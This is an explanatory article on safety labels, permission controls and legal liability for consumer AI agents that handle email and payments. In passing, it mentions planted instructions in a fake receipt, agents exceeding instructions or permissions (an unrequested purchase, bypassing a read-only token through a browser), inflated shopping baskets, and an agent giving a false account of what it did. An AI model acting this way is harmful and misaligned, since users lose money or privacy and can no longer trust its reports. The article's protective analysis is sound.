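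An agent could deserve an A for finding receipts and a D for negotiating with strangers, so an overall grade of B would mislead people about both. Colours can also confuse people. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people who saw orange and yellow together struggled to tell which meant the greater risk. Consumer Reports still lists research on which kinds of trustmark work for consumers as a next step for its possible "Loyal Agent" mark.

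A label that lists facts lets people apply their own priorities. Chris Franco might accept an agent that keeps copies of his receipts for a year, while someone whose inbox contains letters from a divorce lawyer might not. An auditor can also check a fact such as "deletes copies after 30 days" more easily than a grade of B. But readers have to use the facts to make a decision, and the iPhone users Zhang and colleagues interviewed had trouble even with the terms.

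Detailed information about an agent can also leave out what users need to know. Cao and colleagues name Manus as a product with unusually full information for consumers, including independent audit reports and details of its security controls. Yet Manus was among the agents with the least public safety information in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Both can be true, because a company can document how it protects its servers while publishing almost nothing about how its agent behaves.

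A task-specific warning appears when the user can still change the outcome. Before an agent cancels a storage plan, for example, it could display, "This will delete 41,000 photos, and the company can't restore them." The user doesn't have to remember a grade or work out what a fact implies. Well-timed alerts also helped somewhat in HAT-Lab.

But the software has to detect the danger before it can warn anyone. Making it more sensitive would also produce warnings about harmless cancellations, which would cause approval fatigue.

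These formats suit different moments, so a good scheme would probably combine them. Participants in Cao and colleagues' design sessions generally wanted a brief summary before they started using a tool and finer detail and controls afterwards. An agent following this pattern would show a few facts when the user connects an account and a warning before any step that can't be undone. A grade would be most useful as a minimum standard for selling an agent, since people wouldn't have to read it.

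### A label for the subscription errand

The following label is an illustration. The product doesn't exist and every value is invented.

| Example Agent: cancelling subscriptions | |
|---|---|
| **Version and test** | Version 4.2, tested 3 November 2026 by an independent laboratory. Not valid for later versions. |
| **What it can do** | Read all your email, including login codes. Do almost anything on websites where you log in for it. It can't send email from your account. *Change this* |
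| **What it keeps** | Emails it opens: 30 days. Its notes about you: until you delete them. Deleting doesn't undo any training that has already happened. |
| **Severe failures** | 2 in every 1,000 test tasks (6 in 3,000). The true rate is probably between 1 and 4 in 1,000. Attacks by outsiders not included. |
| **If it goes wrong** | It asks before each cancellation. The company repays losses of up to $200 if you report them within 60 days. |

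The first line gives the version because the test results may not hold after an update. Three of Cao and colleagues' participants complained that companies change their practices without clearly telling users. The line also names an independent tester because many developers described their own apps inaccurately. One participant wanted both a government certificate and a private one, as with organic food, since each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

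The second line describes what the agent's powers could mean for the user. Few people would realise that a shorter phrase, "Read-only mail scope", includes access to login codes. The link at the end leads to the settings, which Apple's labels didn't link to.

The third line covers something people care about when they buy devices, and its last sentence is meant to prevent the misunderstanding about deletion. This line is also the hardest to verify, so the label should describe the 30 days as the company's own claim unless an auditor has confirmed it.

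The fourth line gives counts because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", according to research that Bogucka and colleagues cite. The label would need a public definition of a severe failure, such as cancelling something the user wanted to keep and can't get back on the same terms. If their errands are as difficult as the test tasks, a user who ran the errand monthly would have about a 2.4% chance of at least one severe failure in a year at the measured rate, and about 5% at the top of the range.

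Showing the range also helps shoppers avoid false comparisons. Suppose a rival agent had three severe failures in 3,000 tasks. Its rate would be half the first agent's, but its range would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 1,000 and overlap heavily with the first agent's range. The shopper would do better to choose by the agents' powers or the recourse they offer. Attacks need a separate test because a combined rate would not show how often an agent fails by accident or how often it fails under attack.

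The last line matters most to someone who can't judge the others, but it is also the one a company might resist. The FCC has declined to protect makers of labelled devices from lawsuits, and Legal 500 advises them to weigh the marketing advantage of a label against the legal risk of making security claims. A company that prints a failure rate and a repayment limit takes on the same kind of risk. That risk makes the promise more valuable to the user, because a careless company would lose money by making it.

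Nobody has tested this label on consumers. A useful experiment would show some participants the label of a safe agent and others the label of a risky one, ask them to set up the subscription errand, and record which accounts they connect, not just how much they say they trust the agent. If both groups connected the same accounts, the label would have failed to influence their choices, even if everyone had read and understood it.

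## Limiting what an agent can do, and recovering losses

A user who can't tell a safe agent from a risky one can still limit the damage that either could do. The expected loss from an errand is

expected loss = probability of failure × cost of failure.

After 60 errands without a failure, the probability of failure on each errand could still be as high as 5%, but the size of the loss is often easier to control. If the agent can spend from a credit card with a $5,000 limit, a 5% failure rate could lose the user an average of up to $250 an errand. If it can spend only from an account that holds $100, the average loss is at most $5. Even if the agent fails every time, it can't spend more than $100 before the user refills the account.

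An account balance limits what an agent can spend, but not which photos it deletes or which letters it forwards. It also doesn't prevent every debt. An agent with no payment card could cancel a gym membership early, and the gym could still charge the user its $150 fee.

### Six controls

| Control | What enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
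| Read-only scope | The mail provider's servers | Sending and deleting through that connection | Reading everything, including login codes | Automatic replies and tidying |
| Drafts without sending | Usually the agent's scaffold | Mail that goes out before the user reads it | Errors the user overlooks | Replies while the user is away |
| Separate mailbox | The mail provider's servers and a forwarding filter | Access to the rest of the user's mail | Misuse of whatever the user forwards | Setup time and most older mail |
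| One-time card number | The card issuer | Repeat charges and theft of the real number | One wrong purchase | Convenience, since each purchase needs a new number |
| Spending cap | The bank, the card issuer or the scaffold | Spending above the cap | Bad purchases below it | Larger purchases |
| Revocation | Whoever issued the access | Later access | Anything already done or copied | The agent's help with that account |

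Gmail has no scope that lets a program write drafts but not send them, so a drafts-only setting works only if the agent's company removes or blocks the agent's tool for sending. For a firmer limit, the user can grant read-only access, have the agent write its reply in the chat, and paste the text into Gmail, which takes a few seconds per message.

Gmail has no permission that limits an agent to mail from particular senders, but a user can work around this with a separate mailbox. The user opens a second account, sets a filter in the first to forward any message with "receipt" or "renewal" in the subject line, and connects only the second account to the agent, which then can't read other mail, such as letters from a doctor. Gmail's forwarding filters apply only to new mail, so the user has to forward old receipts by hand or wait up to a year for annual renewals to appear. A fake receipt containing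 instructions planted for the agent would also pass the filter. The second address shouldn't be the recovery address for any other account, because the agent could then receive password-reset links.

Some card issuers let customers create card numbers that work only once or only with one shop. A one-time number suits a single purchase, but a subscription needs one that keeps working with the same company. Closing that number stops the payments but doesn't end the contract.

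A spending cap is more secure if a bank enforces it than if the user types it as an instruction to the agent. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, suggests a separate checking account with a small balance and instant alerts. The balance limits the agent's spending only if the user turns off overdrafts and automatic top-ups.

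A spending cap doesn't prevent poor choices below it. A $100 cap, for example, wouldn't stop a $70 order from growing by 40%, to $98. Consumer protection expert Lindsay Owens told CBS News that Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, had increased the average basket by almost 40% compared with ordinary browsing. Sparky may not have caused the whole difference, because shoppers who planned to buy more may be more likely to use it.

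The user has to revoke each kind of access separately. They can withdraw a token in the mail provider's settings, but they have to sign out to end a browser session and change any password the agent has stored. If the agent could make payments, the user should also tell the bank, for legal reasons explained below.

### What a limit in code can promise

Suppose a model obeys the instruction "never send email" 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 occasions on which it could send something, the chance of at least one breach is

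1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If an agent tries to send email 1,000 times with a read-only token, all 1,000 attempts fail, whatever an attacker's email contains. Deterministic enforcement has this advantage, but only for actions that go through the code that enforces the limit. If the user has also signed in to Gmail in the agent's browser, the agent can click "Send" there without using the token.

The code that enforces an agent's limits can also contain mistakes. None of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner surveyed comes with a proof that this code is correct. They recommend proving it correct first, because it is a small share of an agent's software and the rest then doesn't need to be as trustworthy.

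Some of those systems also control where information can go. They label data as private or public and block private data from going to public destinations. This could keep a mother's message about losing her job out of a streaming service's cancellation form. But someone has to choose the labels, and a fixed rule can block things the user wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that allows passport details to go only to the websites of recognised airlines, which would also stop a user who wanted to send them to a specialist travel service.

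No such rule can distinguish an email the user wants from one they don't. Code can check the recipient, the size of the message or whether it has an attachment. But suppose the agent writes two emails to a gym, one cancelling the user's membership and the other cancelling their daughter's. The emails may differ only by a digit in the membership number, so a rule about mail to the gym would allow both or block both. A model might choose correctly if it had enough information about the family, but then the protection would depend on the model's judgement again. Code is better used to limit what the agent can do, while the user checks the most important choices within that limit.

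### The subscription errand with limits

The user could divide the errand into finding subscriptions and cancelling them. To find them, the agent needs only the second mailbox or read-only access to the first, with no card or stored passwords. The user would still get most of the benefit. Chris Franco told CBS News that sorting his receipts by hand would have taken him hours. Many people already make a similar distinction. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order.

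The user then marks what to cancel, looks up any early-exit fees and downloads the photos from the storage plan. Whether to let the agent do the cancelling depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent mishandles 2% of cancellations, and the user could do each one in five minutes. If a mistake with a streaming plan costs $10 to put right, handing over four of them saves 20 minutes for an expected loss of 80 cents. If the mistakes would cost $300 each, perhaps because the old prices are no longer available, the expected loss is $24. That is worth it only to someone who values their time at more than $72 an hour. (The failure rate and costs are invented.)

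For the streaming plans, the user can log the agent in to one website at a time and sign it out afterwards, so that a mistake affects only one account. If the company lets users pause a plan, that is safer than cancelling. When the agent has finished, the user can revoke its access to the mailbox and restore that access next year.

### Whether the user pays for overspending

Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that someone who gives an agent their card details makes it an authorised user. He said US federal law doesn't protect them if the agent overspends, and that their only remedy is to cut it off. He is probably right about the law in most cases of overspending, but users have other remedies besides cutting off the agent.

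Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. Section 1005.2(m), reproduced in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

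An AI agent isn't obviously a "person", but that may not help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that the user made the transfer. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, the user gave that company the means of access.

Lawyers disagree about how clear this is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the American law firm Goodwin, calls the question between users and banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that consumers' use of AI could dramatically increase what banks owe. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the banks' own trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association, is more cautious than Goodwin's paper and concludes that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes.

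Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority is what others can reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. Under the official comments, a cardholder who gives someone the card is again liable if that person exceeds their authority, unless the cardholder has told the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

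Geoffrey Fowler's egg purchase would be harder to dispute than the case Wood describes. Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, so he could argue that he never authorised a purchase. But he had logged it in to a shop that had his card on file, which the issuer might treat as implied authority. The eggs also arrived, so he would have trouble showing that he received no benefit.

A user has a better case if an attacker caused the payment. Under the comments on credit cards, a transaction is unauthorised if someone obtained the card, "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The comment on debit cards is narrower and covers a person who obtained the means of access through fraud. An attacker who steals a card number through the agent fits both descriptions. An attacker who plants an instruction that makes the agent pay never obtains the card, so the credit card wording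 fits better, though neither comment mentions AI agents.

### Other ways to get money back

A credit card holder can sometimes refuse to pay the card issuer because of a dispute with the shop. Regulation Z generally requires that they first try to settle the dispute with the shop, and that the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. They can withhold only what they still owe for the purchase. Fowler's $31.43 order would normally have been too small. The bigger problem is that the shop may have done nothing wrong if it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

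The big card networks have voluntarily gone further than the law requires, according to the Consumer Bankers Association, by removing cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions and adding rights to reverse a charge. The liability protection doesn't help if the network treats the agent's purchase as authorised. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by agents. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents may send payments through newer systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), which might not offer the same protection. For now, a credit card is probably a safer choice for an agent than a debit card or one of these newer systems.

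The user can also complain to the agent's company. As Wood says, nobody can sue a bot, but they can sue the company that runs it. As Goodwin's article on Mondaq explains, current law doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds the user's instructions. The user might claim breach of contract, so the terms of service matter. The user can check them for a limit on the company's liability and any promise to compensate users for mistakes. If the terms limit liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is greater, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone using the free version at most $100.

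A user needs evidence of what they asked the agent to do, whichever legal route they take. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes will depend on who can prove what the user authorised. Visa now requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Users should also keep their original request and screenshots of the transactions. They should promptly tell the bank, preferably in writing, that the agent is no longer allowed to make payments. Under both regulations, the user's liability for later payments depends on whether they have notified the bank or card issuer, and disconnecting the agent in its own app might not count as notice.

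American regulators had not settled these questions by late 2026. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for handling payment disputes, found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this wasn't the time for new laws on agents. Ferguson warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, but that warning gives users no new right to a refund.

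### Payments and terms in Britain

In the UK, as in the EU, whether a customer can get a refund depends mainly on whether they consented to the payment. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a bank to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, but a customer who was grossly negligent with their login details can lose this protection.

For many online payments, banks must also confirm the customer's identity with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone, and show the customer the amount and the recipient. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes ways an agent might still pay unsupervised. For example, the customer could prove their identity once during setup or put a shop on a trusted list. Because the customer would then have agreed to future payments in general, a bank could argue that they had agreed to a mistaken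 one. The article found no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

British regulators have put more pressure on the companies. Four of them said in a joint statement, described by Lewis Silkin, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also discussed Muse with Meta before Muse launched in the UK in November. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that Meta had changed its terms "to make them fairer", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, which doesn't report which terms changed. The CMA plans to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta has also agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data protection regulator, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

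### Losses that nobody can reverse

A bank can return money, but nobody can recall a private email after a stranger has read it. The user can replace a leaked card number or password but not their medical history, and deleting the agent's copy doesn't delete the stranger's. Compensation is possible in principle, but the user would have to discover the leak, trace it to the agent and put a value on the harm.

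A user should therefore think at least as carefully about what an agent can read as about what it can spend. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the security company Descope, told Tom's Guide in *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that he considers email, passwords and payment details the riskiest things to share. He uses agents for product research, where they only gather information, and would never let one wire money. Product research exposes little private data if the agent can't read the user's inbox.

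### Who should carry the burden

Wood thinks users should manage the risk themselves. "Don't be lazy," he told CBS News, and he advises people to use their cards themselves when they shop. Franco is far more enthusiastic about agents, but he also thinks users should give them strict instructions and monitor what they do.

There are good reasons to leave some of the responsibility with users. Only the user knows which photos are irreplaceable, and a low spending limit is only a minor inconvenience. If companies repaid the losses from every mistake, users would have less reason to be careful, and some would claim for purchases they simply regretted. Other users would pay for these repayments through higher prices.

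Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that leaving consumers with the burden of evaluating AI models is "not sustainable for building trust". She wants independent evaluators and other groups to provide guidance. Her argument also applies to monitoring, since noticing unusual behaviour requires a record of what is normal and a way to compare the agent's actions with it over time. Tang says large companies probably have this already, but that it is much harder for an average user to get. She adds that revoking access helps only as far as an organisation can see what has already happened and respond to it.

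Matt Fredrikson, a founder of the security company Gray Swan, told CBS News that he gives his agents a fair amount of freedom and watches them with tools that his company builds. He advises ordinary users to ask the agent for a plain-language summary of what it did. That is a much weaker check, because an agent can give a false explanation, as Muse did to Jason Aten.

Tang has the stronger case on who should prevent failures. A user can limit the damage from a mistake, but only the company can make the agent fail less often. The company can also protect everyone with less work. If each of Muse's ten million downloads represented one user, and each user spent an hour setting up a second mailbox and a limited bank account, that would take ten million hours in total. Meta could build similar limits into the product once and turn them on by default. People who write to the user can't set any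 of these controls, so they depend on the user and the company.

Until companies provide safer defaults, users have good reason to set their own limits, but those who don't shouldn't automatically bear the loss. The $50 limit on credit card customers' liability for unauthorized charges is a possible model, because it makes the issuer bear the rest. A similar rule for agents would give users some reason to be careful and companies a much stronger reason to reduce mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the legal limits on consumers' losses with giving people the confidence to pay electronically, but it thinks new laws on agents may be unnecessary and suggests that the industry consider writing its own rules.
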